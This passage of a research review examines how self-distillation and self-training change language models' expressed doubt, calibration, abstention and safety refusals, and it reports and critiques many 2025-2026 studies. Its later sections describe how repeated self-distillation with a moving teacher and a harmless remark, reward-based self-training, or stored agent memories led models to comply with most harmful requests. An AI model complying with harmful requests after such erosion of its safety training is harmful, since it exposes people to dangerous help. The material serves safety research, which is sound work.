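| Qwen3-8B, self-distillation | 72.7% | 78.7% |
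| Olmo-3-7B, reinforcement learning | 62.0% | 84.0% |
| Olmo-3-7B, self-distillation | 69.1% | 75.5% |

Self-distilled models were more accurate on a single attempt, but extra attempts helped them less. In a separate task, models had to find a path through a small network with several valid routes, some shorter than others. The self-distilled models relied on the easy routes and failed on a test that required the others. Giving the teacher more varied examples did not restore the variety of routes.

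The theorem assumes a frozen teacher, but the experiments used a moving-average teacher. The narrowing also doesn't always happen. When Kaur and colleagues gave a larger teacher full solutions, the student produced slightly more distinct answers per problem (6.7 instead of 6.0) and solved about as many problems in 16 attempts.

### Where less doubt goes with higher accuracy

Self-distillation can improve accuracy while making reasoning shorter and less hesitant. Hübotter and colleagues trained models on science questions and on tool use, which requires turning a request into the correct software command. On chemistry, self-distillation raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 41.2% to 80.9%, compared with 74.5% for reinforcement learning. On tool use, accuracy rose from 57.5% to 68.5%, compared with 67.7%. Across all tasks and both models, self-distillation averaged 70.2% and reinforcement learning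 66.6%, and self-distillation's responses were up to 11 times shorter. They also contained fewer expressions of doubt, so much of the doubt was unnecessary for these tasks.

Kim and colleagues attribute the difference to the variety of the problems. The chemistry set has 2,400 questions of only six kinds, such as balancing a reaction or calculating a molecular weight, and the test questions are of the same kinds. A model can learn a routine for each kind and apply it without expressing doubt. Their mathematics training used about 14,000 distinct problems, and the competition problems in the tests were unlike most of them.

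To test this explanation, they trained Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning mode off, on between 1 and 512 mathematics problems. With up to 128 problems, self-distillation quickly reached high scores on the training problems, with responses up to eight times shorter. With 512, further shortening began to keep the training score below that of reinforcement learning. On unfamiliar competition problems, the self-distilled models did worse than the original. Those trained on the fewest problems did worst and had lost the most doubt words.

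Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) later found the same damage when they repeated the chemistry experiment in *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* They trained Qwen3-8B on one subject at a time and tested it on all five. Self-distillation on chemistry raised accuracy in that subject from 41.3% to 77.7%, compared with 68.9% for reinforcement learning. But it lowered accuracy on materials science from 59.0% to 36.0% and on physics from 59.2% to 46.6%, while reinforcement learning on chemistry slightly improved both. Self-distillation on any of the four sciences lowered average accuracy in the other subjects. The replication also did not reproduce the earlier gain on tool use. Accuracy there fell from 57.9% to 53.5%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 66.3%.

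Adhinarta and colleagues tested models on programming problems kept separate from the training problems, which Hübotter and colleagues had not done. Self-distillation lowered accuracy on the new problems by 2.5, 0.5 and 9.9 points in three models, whereas reinforcement learning raised it in all three. These results weaken the case that short, confident reasoning is harmless, but they do not show that the loss of expressed doubt caused the drops in accuracy, because a model that had memorised answers to familiar problems would also do badly on new ones.

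### Why rarity does not explain the loss

Before training, the DeepSeek model wrote a doubt word about once every 70 tokens on hard problems. If self-distillation removed behaviours in order of rarity, these words should have been among the last to decline. They declined because the teacher had a solution, which pushed the model towards expressing less doubt.

Kaur and colleagues' comparison of teachers with and without solutions supports this most clearly, because the student, the problems and the initial frequency of the words were the same. When the larger teacher had no solution, the share of doubt and revision words in the student's responses barely changed, from 1.080% to 1.074% of tokens. When the teacher had a solution, the share fell to 0.850%. The declines in individual words also did not follow their rarity. "Wait", the most common of the seven words they list, became a third less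 frequent. "Okay", the next most common, fell by 5%, while the much rarer "alternatively" became slightly more frequent. However, "verify", the rarest, fell the most, by 60%.

In their self-distillation experiments, checking words were the least common of the three families and declined the most. Three families are too few to establish a pattern, but rarity may play some part. A doubt word can be common across a response but improbable at the point where it occurs. Kim and colleagues found that entropy at doubt words was 3.5 times the average, so the model often had several plausible ways to continue. A training loop that sharpens the model's predictions without any extra text could suppress doubt at points where a doubt word was not the most likely option. However, in Kaur and colleagues' comparison, training without solutions left doubt almost unchanged.

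All of this evidence depends on counting words. The counts include some words that need not express doubt and miss phrases such as "I'm not entirely sure", which contains none of the ten words on the list used by Kim and colleagues. Kim and colleagues therefore had another language model, GPT-5.4, count every expression of uncertainty. It found an average of 21.4 per response before training, 9.2 after self-distillation and 24.4 after reinforcement learning. The word counts changed in the same directions, although they were far higher.

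Self-distillation does not always affect all expressions of doubt in the same way. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) uses a teacher that differs from the student in its internal activations. Where the model was estimating its uncertainty, this teacher discouraged the tentative words "probably" and "perhaps" but encouraged "wait" and "actually", which signal revision. These changes would partly cancel out in a single count of all such words.

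Doubt words can also become more frequent. In *Teach Yourself Where to Look* (2026), their density rose substantially during standard on-policy self-distillation, and wrong answers contained more of them than right ones. The teacher's mode of reasoning may sometimes explain such a rise. Adhinarta and colleagues examined a version of the method in which the teacher reasons at length and the student does not. Giving the teacher the solution barely changed its predictions, and the student mainly learned to reason more like the teacher.

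Wrong answers can contain more doubt than right ones, so a lower count of words like "maybe" may mean that a model has become overconfident or that it gets stuck less often. Telling these cases apart requires a record of whether the doubt occurred where the reasoning was wrong. The counts also cover only the reasoning, and a model that no longer writes "maybe" there may still report low confidence in its final answer.

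## Stated confidence and admitting ignorance

A model can end its answer with "Confidence: 0.6" even if its reasoning contains no hedging words such as "maybe". Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 60 right and states a confidence of 0.9 each time. Its average confidence exceeds its accuracy by 30 percentage points. Lowering every figure to 0.6 would close this gap, but the figures still wouldn't help anyone tell right answers from wrong ones. If the model instead stated 0.95 for its right answers and 0.85 for its wrong ones, the figures would separate the two perfectly, but the model would be about as overconfident as before. In both cases, it would still answer all 100 questions without ever answering "I don't know".

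Three things can change separately: how confident a model says it is, whether it states higher confidence for right answers than for wrong ones (discrimination), and how often it declines to answer (abstention). Calibration is often poor before self-distillation begins. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models, the usual starting point, are significantly worse calibrated than the base models they are made from.

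### Why a teacher's confidence does not suit its student

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Illusion of Certainty* that context-conditioned self-distillation teaches a model to be more confident than its own knowledge justifies. Let $\mu(x)$ be the student's chance of answering prompt $x$ correctly, and $\mu_T(x,c)$ the teacher's chance when it is also given the extra text $c$. A model that solves a problem 30% of the time might solve it 98% of the time with a worked solution in its prompt. A student that copies the teacher's justified confidence of 0.98 would then be badly overconfident when answering without that solution.

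The student can't reproduce the teacher's figure exactly, because that figure depends on text the student doesn't see. Zhang and colleagues prove that the best prediction from the prompt alone, judged by squared error, is the student's own chance of success:

$$\mathbb{E}[\mu_T(x,c)\mid x]=\mu(x)$$

This equation assumes that the extra text is a fair sample of helpful and unhelpful text. Suppose half of all hints raise the chance of success from 30% to 50%, and the other half lower it to 10%. The average is still 30%, so a student that learned the average would be well calibrated. In practice, developers show the teacher text chosen to help, such as correct solutions. This selection, rather than the extra information itself, raises the average above $\mu(x)$.

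However, the argument has a gap, because in on-policy training the teacher predicts the confidence figure that should follow the student's answer rather than its own answer. If the teacher compared the student's answer with the solution, it could predict a low figure whenever they disagreed. The student would then learn to state less confidence on problems it tends to get wrong. Whether confidence rises therefore depends on how teachers behave in practice. In one of the two methods that Zhang and colleagues tested, the prompt encouraged high figures because its example solution ended with "Confidence: 1.0".

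### Confidence rose, but accuracy rose more

Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on science questions and tool use, and asked the models to state their confidence between 0 and 1 after each answer. One training method gave the teacher a solution from the dataset. The other, from Hübotter and colleagues, gave it one of the model's own successful responses. In the table's discrimination scores, a tie in confidence between a correct and a wrong response counts as a failure.

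| Model and task | Teacher's extra text | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap (points) | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, science | Before training | 0.897 | 31.0% | 58.7 | 0.307 |
| | Dataset solution | 0.972 | 49.1% | 48.1 | 0.387 |
| | Own solution | 0.935 | 80.6% | 12.9 | 0.571 |
| Qwen3-8B, tool use | Before training | 0.971 | 64.7% | 32.4 | 0.396 |
| | Dataset solution | 0.996 | 67.6% | 32.0 | 0.085 |
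| | Own solution | 0.973 | 66.2% | 31.1 | 0.504 |
| Olmo-3-7B, science | Before training | 0.831 | 33.8% | 49.3 | 0.488 |
| | Dataset solution | 0.882 | 45.2% | 43.0 | 0.397 |
| | Own solution | 0.949 | 63.0% | 31.9 | 0.505 |
| Olmo-3-7B, tool use | Before training | 0.911 | 54.4% | 36.7 | 0.351 |
| | Dataset solution | 0.981 | 67.6% | 30.5 | 0.503 |
| | Own solution | 0.985 | 68.0% | 30.5 | 0.494 |

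The paper's figures show that self-distillation narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy in all eight comparisons. Mean confidence rose every time, but accuracy rose by more. This contradicts the paper's text, which says the gap widened in almost all settings.

Overconfidence still got worse in one sense. A user deciding whether to check an answer relies on the stated chance of error, which is one minus the confidence. For Qwen3-8B on science, training with dataset solutions cut the stated chance of error from 10.3% to 2.8%, while the actual error rate fell only from 69.0% to 50.9%. The model was wrong about 7 times as often as its stated confidence implied before training, and about 18 times as often afterwards. By this measure, overconfidence clearly increased in six of the eight comparisons and hardly changed in one. It fell for Qwen3-8B on science when the teacher saw the model's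 own solutions, where errors dropped by more than two thirds.

Discrimination improved in all four comparisons with the model's own solutions, but results with dataset solutions were mixed. The worst case, a fall from 0.396 to 0.085 on tool use, probably reflects ties more than wrong rankings. Mean confidence there was 0.996, so the stated confidence must have been nearly the same for almost every answer.

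These results don't establish that the teacher's extra text caused the overconfidence, because reinforcement learning, which uses no such teacher, left models about as badly calibrated. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar stated confidence. It was higher after reinforcement learning than after self-distillation on the model's own solutions in three of four comparisons. For Olmo on science, it was 0.353 after reinforcement learning and 0.286 after self-distillation.

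### Replacing the confidence target

Zhang and colleagues propose a remedy that keeps the teacher's guidance on the reasoning and changes only the stated confidence. For each prompt, the student writes several responses without the extra text, and a checker marks them. The target confidence is the fraction that are correct, so six out of eight gives 0.75. The method replaces the stated confidence with this target, both in the student's response and in the example that the teacher sees, then trains with the usual loss. It remeasures the success rate during training, so the target rises as the model improves.

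In all eight comparisons, the gap between stated confidence and accuracy was smaller than with the standard method, and discrimination was higher, at between 0.555 and 0.669. Accuracy stayed within half a point or improved. For Qwen3-8B on tool use with dataset solutions, the gap went from 32.0 points to −0.7. Olmo remained overconfident by 8 to 23 points. A small average gap can hide errors that cancel out. On science with dataset solutions, Qwen3-8B ended 12 points underconfident on average, but its calibration error was 0.266.

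The benefit persisted when Qwen3-8B trained on tool use and then on chemistry. Its calibration error in chemistry was 0.513 under the standard method and 0.126 with the replaced target. The method does not strictly need a checker. Comparing the student's responses with one that the teacher had written using the solution worked nearly as well, with a calibration error on science of 0.271, compared with 0.266 when using a checker. This version still depends on the teacher having good extra text.

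All responses to a prompt share a target, so the two wrong answers out of eight also get a confidence of 0.75. This figure measures how hard the question is for the model and can't be used to tell which answers are wrong.

Self-distillation can also use a model's internal activations to improve its stated confidence. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) uses a probe, a simple classifier, to estimate from these activations whether an answer is correct, then fine-tunes the model on the estimates. This cut the calibration error of Qwen3-14B's stated confidence from 0.178 to 0.024 on familiar kinds of question and from 0.542 to 0.113 on others. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) instead used the agreement among a model's own answers as the target for Gemma 3 4B. Its pre-registered method gave a negative result, and only a change made afterwards succeeded.

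### Repeated prompting and repeated training

The experiments on privileged teachers don't compare successive rounds. *Beyond Accuracy* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2025) does, and describes overconfidence growing over rounds of "self-improvement". But these are rounds of prompting, in which the model writes feedback on its answer and revises it, with no change to its weights. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, calibration error tended to rise over the rounds, and by the fifth round the most confident answers of Llama-2-7B and a distilled DeepSeek model had become less accurate.

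Huang and colleagues did fine-tune both models, but only once, on a separate dataset of corrected answers. This improved calibration in the Llama model and worsened it in the DeepSeek one. The study therefore provides no evidence about models trained repeatedly on their own outputs. Even for prompting, it isn't settled whether calibration gets better or worse. *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (2025) found that calibration error fell over repeated rounds of self-correction on moral questions.

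Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) provide a better test in *EpiCaR*. Their baseline trains a model for three rounds on its own mathematics solutions, keeping only those that reach the correct answer. They measured confidence by asking the model whether its answer was correct and comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no". The table shows each measure before and after the three rounds. Discrimination here gives half credit for ties, so 0.5 means that confidence does not distinguish correct answers from wrong ones.

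| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 3.3% → 3.5% | 0.841 → 0.838 | 0.525 → 0.491 |
| Llama-3-3B | 7.6% → 7.4% | 0.376 → 0.382 | 0.555 → 0.562 |
| Llama-3-8B | 13.3% → 13.5% | 0.496 → 0.494 | 0.544 → 0.570 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 41.4% → 38.2% | 0.101 → 0.124 | 0.408 → 0.430 |
| Qwen3-4B | 40.7% → 43.2% | 0.093 → 0.273 | 0.676 → 0.765 |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.9% → 49.5% | 0.196 → 0.179 | 0.727 → 0.710 |

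Only one of the six models, Qwen3-4B, had a large loss of calibration, although Yeom and colleagues describe the loss as substantial. Its calibration error nearly tripled while its discrimination improved, so its confidence better separated correct answers from incorrect ones but was less accurate as a probability. The Llama models' accuracy changed so little that the three rounds may have had little effect on them.

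Yeom and colleagues' own method also trains the model to label its solutions as right or wrong. Discrimination then rose in all six models, but calibration error did not always fall. In Qwen3-1.7B, it rose from 0.101 to 0.297.

### Whether uncertainty degrades before accuracy

The rarity argument leads to a conclusion about which behaviours are lost first, and the clearest evidence on that order comes from ordinary fine-tuning. In *Continual Calibration*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) trained models on one labelled task after another and checked how well they still expressed uncertainty on earlier tasks. For each question, the researchers formed a set of every answer option to which the model assigned a probability above a threshold. They chose the threshold so that 90% of the sets would contain the right answer. The percentage of sets that contain the right answer is called the coverage.

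Coverage can fall while accuracy stays the same. Suppose the threshold for including an option in the set is 0.1, and a model gives the right option a probability of 0.2 and a wrong one 0.7. It answers incorrectly, but its set still includes the right option. If later training sharpens these probabilities to 0.02 and 0.95, the model gives the same wrong answer, but its set no longer includes the right option.

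On average, coverage fell by about 3.4 times as many points as accuracy. In the most extreme case, Llama-3 8B's coverage dropped from 0.92 to 0.61 while its accuracy stayed within three points of its starting value. Methods designed to preserve accuracy did not prevent the loss of coverage. In one sequence, mixing in examples from earlier tasks held the accuracy loss to 1.7 points, but coverage still fell by 22.8 points.

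Most of this loss was recoverable. Shihab and colleagues had kept the threshold from before the later training. When they chose a new one using 200 held-out examples per task, the loss fell from 33 points to about 2. The model's probabilities had shifted but still contained usable information about uncertainty. Similarly, Sumit and colleagues found that changing the temperature corrected most of the drift over five rounds of self-training.

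Some of the comparisons also make accuracy look more robust than it was. In the paper's detailed example, coverage on a three-way classification task fell from 0.87 to 0.34 after training on an unrelated task, while accuracy barely changed. But accuracy started at 30%, no better than guessing, so it had little room to fall.

### A teacher that tells the model to abstain

No published experiment appears to have measured abstention before and after several rounds of self-distillation. The closest is a single short run in *AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026), which increased abstention. The teacher was a frozen copy of the model with a two-sentence instruction to answer if the question was answerable and abstain otherwise. The student trained for ten steps on one problem, which involved calculating the price of a 36-minute payphone call without being given the initial rate per minute.

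Qwen3-4B's abstention rate on 404 unanswerable questions rose from 47.0% to 86.1%, and the effect extended to history and graduate-level science. The model did slightly worse on 340 answerable questions, where accuracy fell from 90.6% to 87.1% and needless abstention rose from zero to 3.2%. Qwen3-8B changed by similar amounts. The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, did best after four steps and then abstained too often.

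The student abstained more often than its teacher, the original model with the instruction in its prompt, which abstained on 74.8% of the unanswerable questions. When Li and Gu instead trained on more than a thousand answerable and unanswerable problems, the student abstained on 76.7%, close to the teacher's rate. Training repeatedly on one problem therefore seems to make the student abstain more than its teacher's behaviour would suggest.

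Restoring the missing rate in the payphone problem removed the effect. With the same instruction and number of steps, abstention ended at 45.8%, about where it had started. When a problem is solvable, the instruction barely changes the teacher's predictions, so the student has almost nothing to learn. The outcome depended on both the extra text and the training prompt, and abstention's initial frequency explains neither result.

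Training also made the model's predictions sharper and halved the length of its reasoning on unanswerable questions. Shorter reasoning was accompanied by more abstention here, but by less expressed doubt in the mathematics experiments of Kim and colleagues. Before training, the model identified the missing information in its reasoning for nearly four out of five unanswerable questions, but still answered 42.7% of those questions. Training reduced this to 4.5%.

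A probe could distinguish answerable from unanswerable questions about equally well before and after training. This suggests that, for problems with missing information, the model can represent the distinction it needs to abstain, and that training changed whether it acted on that distinction.

### Losing abstention in ordinary fine-tuning

A teacher with a worked solution doesn't need to say that it doesn't know. This could reduce abstention just as Li and Gu's instruction increased it, but the only evidence is indirect. In *SEAT*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on new facts, some from recent news and some invented. They then asked questions the models could not possibly answer and had people judge whether the responses acknowledged this.

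After standard fine-tuning of all the weights, both models recalled the new facts perfectly, but neither acknowledged ignorance on any of the three datasets. For example, the original Llama model said it was unaware of any death that Kevin Farrell had announced on April 21, 2025 (he had announced Pope Francis's). After training on unrelated invented facts, it answered, "The death of a 14-year-old boy."

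Abstention can thus disappear in one ordinary training run. But the training data consisted of confident answers to questions about unfamiliar people and events, which strongly discourages abstaining. If a model trained on its own unfiltered answers, the data would also include its admissions of ignorance. The experiment also can't establish that the model lost abstention before other abilities, because perfect recall of the new facts doesn't show that those abilities survived.

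Shen and colleagues prevented most of the loss with a method that includes a form of self-distillation. They replaced the names in the training questions with invented ones and trained the model to match its original predictions on these altered questions. For Llama on one of the invented datasets, this alone raised acknowledgements of ignorance from zero to 63%. Freezing 80% of the weights instead gave 81%, and combining the two gave 95%.

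Abstention rates are also easy to misread. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) found that when models chose "Unknown" on a question that offered it, they could answer the same question without that option with about 66% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. Rath (2026), in *What the Abstention Option Measures*, found that training on examples of refusal can make small models that learn from larger ones tend to choose any such option. Some of these models chose it on up to 95% of science questions, all of which had a correct answer.

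Random sampling can also produce apparent losses. Rath ran each model twice, with no training in between, on questions about social stereotypes that lacked the information needed to answer. In the least stable model, 27% of the abstentions in one run became stereotyped answers in the other. A fall in abstentions of that size after a round of self-distillation could therefore occur even if training had changed nothing.

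## Loss of refusals

Researchers have directly tested whether refusals survive repeated self-distillation, but they have not done this for abstention. In October 2026, Abdel Sadek and colleagues reported that two models trained on their own safe replies to harmful requests ended up complying with almost every request in a standard safety test. Both models had initially refused or safely deflected every training request. The loop therefore removed the most common response to those requests, which the rarity argument does not predict.

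### Twenty requests and a harmless remark

The two main models were Qwen3 14B and Phi-4 14B, both with open weights. Another language model wrote 20 harmful training requests on subjects such as weapons, crime, hacking and self-harm. Training used one request and one reply at a time, and the teacher changed after every update.

The teacher's extra text was a short remark, and each remark was used unchanged for every request. One was a word of praise, and another mentioned a liking for an animal, unrelated to the requests. A third, the control, was an instruction to the model not to help.

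Neither the praise nor the unrelated remark contains an instruction to comply. When the researchers added them to the original models' prompts, without any training, the models complied with harmful requests no more often than before.

The researchers trained the models both off-policy and on-policy. In the on-policy version, the remark came after the student's reply, so the teacher saw the whole reply before predicting its words again.

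The researchers measured the result on two sets of requests not used in training. SORRY-Bench has 440 unsafe requests, and a judge model classifies each reply as complying or refusing. StrongREJECT has 313, and its judge scores how harmful each reply is, from 0 to 100%.

### How far refusals fell

Off-policy training with praise removed the most refusals. Compliance on SORRY-Bench rose from 26% to 94% for Phi-4 and from 31% to 97% for Qwen3. The proportional loss of refusals, $L$, was 92% for Phi-4 and 96% for Qwen3. The unrelated remark raised Phi-4's compliance to as much as 89%. On-policy training raised compliance less, to between 47% and 57% after praise and to 73% for Qwen3 after the unrelated remark. The instruction not to help prevented the loss in both versions.

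Scores held up on the mathematics and instruction-following tests (GSM8K and IFEval), so a developer who ran only those would have noticed nothing.

The researchers also replaced the fixed remark with comments from a smaller model playing a user, either an enthusiastic learner or someone who valued practical advice. Both users had instructions to accept refusals and never ask for an exception, but Qwen3's compliance still rose from 31% to as much as 64% off-policy and 55% on-policy. In the on-policy version, the user had to respond positively to whatever Qwen3 wrote, so it praised the early refusals and later praised Qwen3's compliance too.

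These figures show how large the loss can get, not its size after a typical run. For each condition, the researchers tested the model after every epoch (one pass through the 20 requests) on a smaller set of questions. They excluded degenerate models and reported the epoch with the most harmful compliance. In the off-policy version with praise, this was the fourth epoch for Phi-4 (80 updates) and the sixth for Qwen3 (120 updates). The on-policy models took 600 and 1,000 updates, at lower learning rates. Because the amount of training differed, the comparison does not establish that on-policy training is safer. The selection rule makes the control result more convincing, because even the control's most compliant epoch showed no clear rise in harmful compliance.

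Compliance rates also overstate the practical danger. When asked for a guide to killing a polar bear, the trained Qwen3 model recommended a broadsword and obsidian-tipped arrows, which counts as compliance but would not help anyone. In some conditions, harmfulness scores rose less than compliance. For example, when a quarter of the training requests were harmful, Qwen3's compliance after off-policy training was 72%, but its harmfulness score was 18%, up from 11%.

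### The part played by the moving teacher

The loss of refusals depended on letting each student become the next teacher. When the researchers repeated the off-policy training with praise but kept the original model as the teacher throughout, compliance did not rise. They also fine-tuned the original models on the 20 safe replies the first teacher had written. This slightly reduced compliance, so those replies were harmless as training data.

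This differs from the loss of doubt in mathematical reasoning, where a frozen teacher given a worked solution was enough to cause it. That teacher expressed less doubt from the start, whereas a teacher with a word of praise in its prompt still refused.

The effect also grew with each step up in model size across six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. After off-policy training with praise, compliance fell slightly in the smallest model and rose by 64 percentage points in the largest. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that larger models react more strongly to text in their prompts, which gives the student more to learn from. The smaller models also complied more often before training, so their compliance had less room to rise.

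### Mixing in harmless prompts

In early trials, self-distillation on randomly chosen harmless prompts did not reduce refusals. Mixing such prompts with harmful ones protected refusals less than this result might suggest. The table shows compliance on SORRY-Bench after training with praise on 20 prompts, a mix of harmful prompts and harmless questions such as how many days a leap year has.

| Harmful prompts | Qwen3, off-policy | Qwen3, on-policy | Phi-4, off-policy | Phi-4, on-policy |
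|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31% | 31% | 26% | 26% |
| 15 of 20 | 88% | 49% | 99% | 79% |
| 10 of 20 | 84% | 48% | 94% | 98% |
| 5 of 20 | 72% | 14% | 90% | 75% |

Five harmful prompts were enough to remove most refusals in three of the four columns. In the fourth, compliance fell below its starting level. The paper describes the effect as weaker than with harmful prompts alone. This is true of Qwen3, but Phi-4's on-policy compliance was higher in every mixture than after training on harmful prompts alone. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the learning rates varied, so small differences mean little.

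The paper gives no figures for its early trials with harmless prompts alone, which makes their result less certain. The researchers later showed that harmless prompts chosen to weaken refusals could do so, raising compliance to between 53% and 83%. They also trained the models on 20 harmless prompts that they expected to do the least damage. Qwen3's compliance fell slightly, but Phi-4's rose from 26% to 55% off-policy and 47% on-policy. Harmless prompts can therefore weaken refusals in at least one model even when they are not chosen to do so.

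All this evidence comes from two model families and very small training sets. A developer would normally use thousands of prompts, most of them unrelated to safety, and the extra text would be a useful solution or correction. Abdel Sadek and colleagues do not establish whether refusals would also become less common in a loop designed to improve a model's programming ability.

### Refusal was the majority response

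Before training, Qwen3 explicitly refused 19 of the 20 training requests, usually in a single sentence. It answered the other, about improvised weapons, with general advice on legality and safety. If self-distillation removed the less likely responses to each prompt, it should have removed any tendency to comply and made refusal more certain.

Under both sampling drift and sharpening, the likelier response usually takes over. Neither can explain why almost all refusals disappeared across three random seeds, or why the outcome depended on the remark.

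Every training prompt in the main experiments called for refusal, so refusal was not rare across prompts either. When the researchers made harmful prompts rarer, Qwen3 lost fewer refusals. If rarity across prompts were the cause, it should have lost more.

The rarity argument could still hold if refusals were rare when the model was first trained, since this might make refusal a weak component even though it is nearly certain on harmful requests. The experiments do not rule this out, because the researchers did not compare refusal with a harmless habit learned from equally few examples. But in the control, which used the same model, requests and moving teacher, the models kept their refusals when the remark told them not to help. The direction of the change therefore depended on the teacher's extra text, which counts against weakness as a sufficient explanation.

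### Small changes to the opening words

Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that the remark slightly changes the probabilities of the teacher's first few tokens, and that the loop amplifies this change. Suppose the remark multiplies the odds that a reply opens with a refusal by some factor $r$, and the student matches its teacher exactly. If $o_t$ stands for the student's odds after round $t$, then

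$$o_t = r^{\,t}\,o_0 \quad \text{(moving teacher)}, \qquad o_t = r\,o_0 \quad \text{(frozen teacher)}$$

As a hypothetical example, suppose the model opens with a refusal 99% of the time and the remark halves the odds of refusal. After one round, the student refuses 98% of the time, and the rate stays there in later rounds if the teacher is frozen. With a moving teacher, the rate falls to 86% after four rounds, 44% after seven and 9% after ten. A model that starts at 99.9% shows the same drop three or four rounds later, so a high starting rate delays the loss but does not prevent it. If the remark raises the odds of refusal, as an instruction not to help should, each round makes refusal more likely.

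The opening of a reply largely determines the rest. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) found that the safety-trained Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of harmful requests. The version without safety training gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the same requests. When the researchers started its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate of harmful replies fell to 2.1%. So even a model with no safety training had learned how a refusal normally continues.

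Safety training can work mainly by changing how replies begin. Qi and colleagues took harmful replies and compared how models with and without safety training predicted each token. The predictions differed far more at the first few tokens than later on. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) suggests that this is because the later tokens are already easy to predict once a reply has started as a refusal, so training on them teaches the model little.

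Abdel Sadek and colleagues similarly compared the original Qwen3 model with its self-distilled versions. The versions moved further from the original as training went on, and most of the difference was at the start of the reply. This fits their explanation, but a similar pattern would probably appear whatever had caused the models to stop refusing, because a refusal and a compliant answer normally differ from the first words. A stronger test would hold the opening tokens' probabilities fixed during self-distillation and check whether refusals survived.

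The explanation fits Phi-4 less well. Phi-4 explicitly refused fewer than half of the training requests and often offered safe help instead. For instance, when asked how to hack into an account, it offered to explain how to secure one. Such a reply already opens with "I can help you", so Phi-4 must also have changed how it continued after a cooperative opening. The paper reports the comparison by token position only for Qwen3.

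Another problem with the calculation above is that it requires a remark that makes refusal less likely from the first round, but the praise and the unrelated remark did not raise the original models' compliance. They may have lowered the probability of refusal on the training requests by too little to show up as extra compliance, or a remark's effect may change direction as the model changes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues present the hypothesis as a partial explanation and leave for future work the question of which remarks cause the loss.

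A change in the opening tokens can also make a model safer. In *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), the extra text encouraged safe reasoning, and the updates were again concentrated near the early tokens that determine whether the model complies.

### Self-training with rewards

Refusals also decline when models train themselves by solving problems for a reward. These models learn from whether their solutions work, whereas self-distillation trains a model to match a teacher's predictions. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested four models trained with a method called Absolute Zero, in which one model invents programming tasks and tries to solve them, and a computer checks the results.

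The table compares each model before and after training. HarmBench contains 400 harmful requests, and RedCode-Gen contains 160 requests for malicious code.

| Starting model | Safe replies on HarmBench | Refusals on RedCode-Gen |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.0% → 59.5% | – |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 64.8% → 57.0% | – |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 70.5% → 63.5% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 66.5% → 60.8% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

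The smaller coding model went from refusing 50 of the 160 code requests to refusing one, while its score on a mathematics benchmark rose from 54.0% to 72.6%. When Shao and colleagues ran the training themselves for 200 steps and tested two 7B models every ten steps, safety declined gradually.

These results look more favourable to the rarity argument. The two coding models lost 98% and 85% of their refusals of requests for malicious code, where refusal was the minority response, while the four models tested on HarmBench lost only 7% to 12% of their safe replies, which were the majority. However, the training consisted of programming tasks that always called for code, which would encourage a model to write code when asked, no matter how often it had refused before. The two tests also count different things, since a reply can be safe without being a refusal.

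This kind of training can make models refuse harmful requests less often, even if they refused nearly all of them at first. In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, Liu, Fu and Ho (2026) trained three small chat models for 500 steps with two reward-based methods, including Absolute Zero. The models refused 96% to 99% of 520 harmful requests before training and about 70% to 75% afterwards. Most of the drop came in the first 200 steps.

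Liu and colleagues also identified a small group of internal features, less than 2% of the total, that contributed to refusal. Switching these off in a Llama model reduced refusals from 96.2% to 48.7%, while switching off the same number of randomly chosen features had no consistent effect. A behaviour that relies on so few features might be easy to disrupt, however often the model uses it. But about half of the refusals remained, so these features cannot be the whole mechanism.

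Models can also lose refusals without reward-based training. Shao and colleagues used ordinary fine-tuning to train the original smaller coding model on correct solutions produced during its Absolute Zero training, a procedure close to one round of fine-tuning on sampled answers. Its rate of safe replies on HarmBench fell from 70.5% to 52.3%, compared with 63.5% after the reward-based training. They found nothing explicitly harmful in the training data and suggest that the pressure to do well at the task was a main cause.

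The filter may also have contributed, because keeping only correct solutions produced a dataset in which the model always did what the prompt asked. Abdel Sadek and colleagues' frozen-teacher tests used the model's safe replies to harmful requests, and refusals persisted. The experiments differ in many other ways, but the contrast suggests that the content of self-generated text matters more than the fact that the model wrote it.

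### Fewer refusals without any training

The largest fall in refusals that Shao and colleagues report came from text added to an agent's prompt, without further training. The programming agent, based on Qwen3-Coder-480B, worked through 50 software problems three times and stored summaries of successful strategies. With these summaries in its prompt, it refused 54.4% of requests for malicious code, down from 99.4%. Successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%, and about a quarter of the replies with summaries were neither refusals nor successful attacks.

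The model's weights had not changed, and without the memory it would refuse as before. The figures therefore measure the influence of the memory, not whether self-training erases refusals. Telling the model to treat the summaries as reference material raised refusals to 66.9%.

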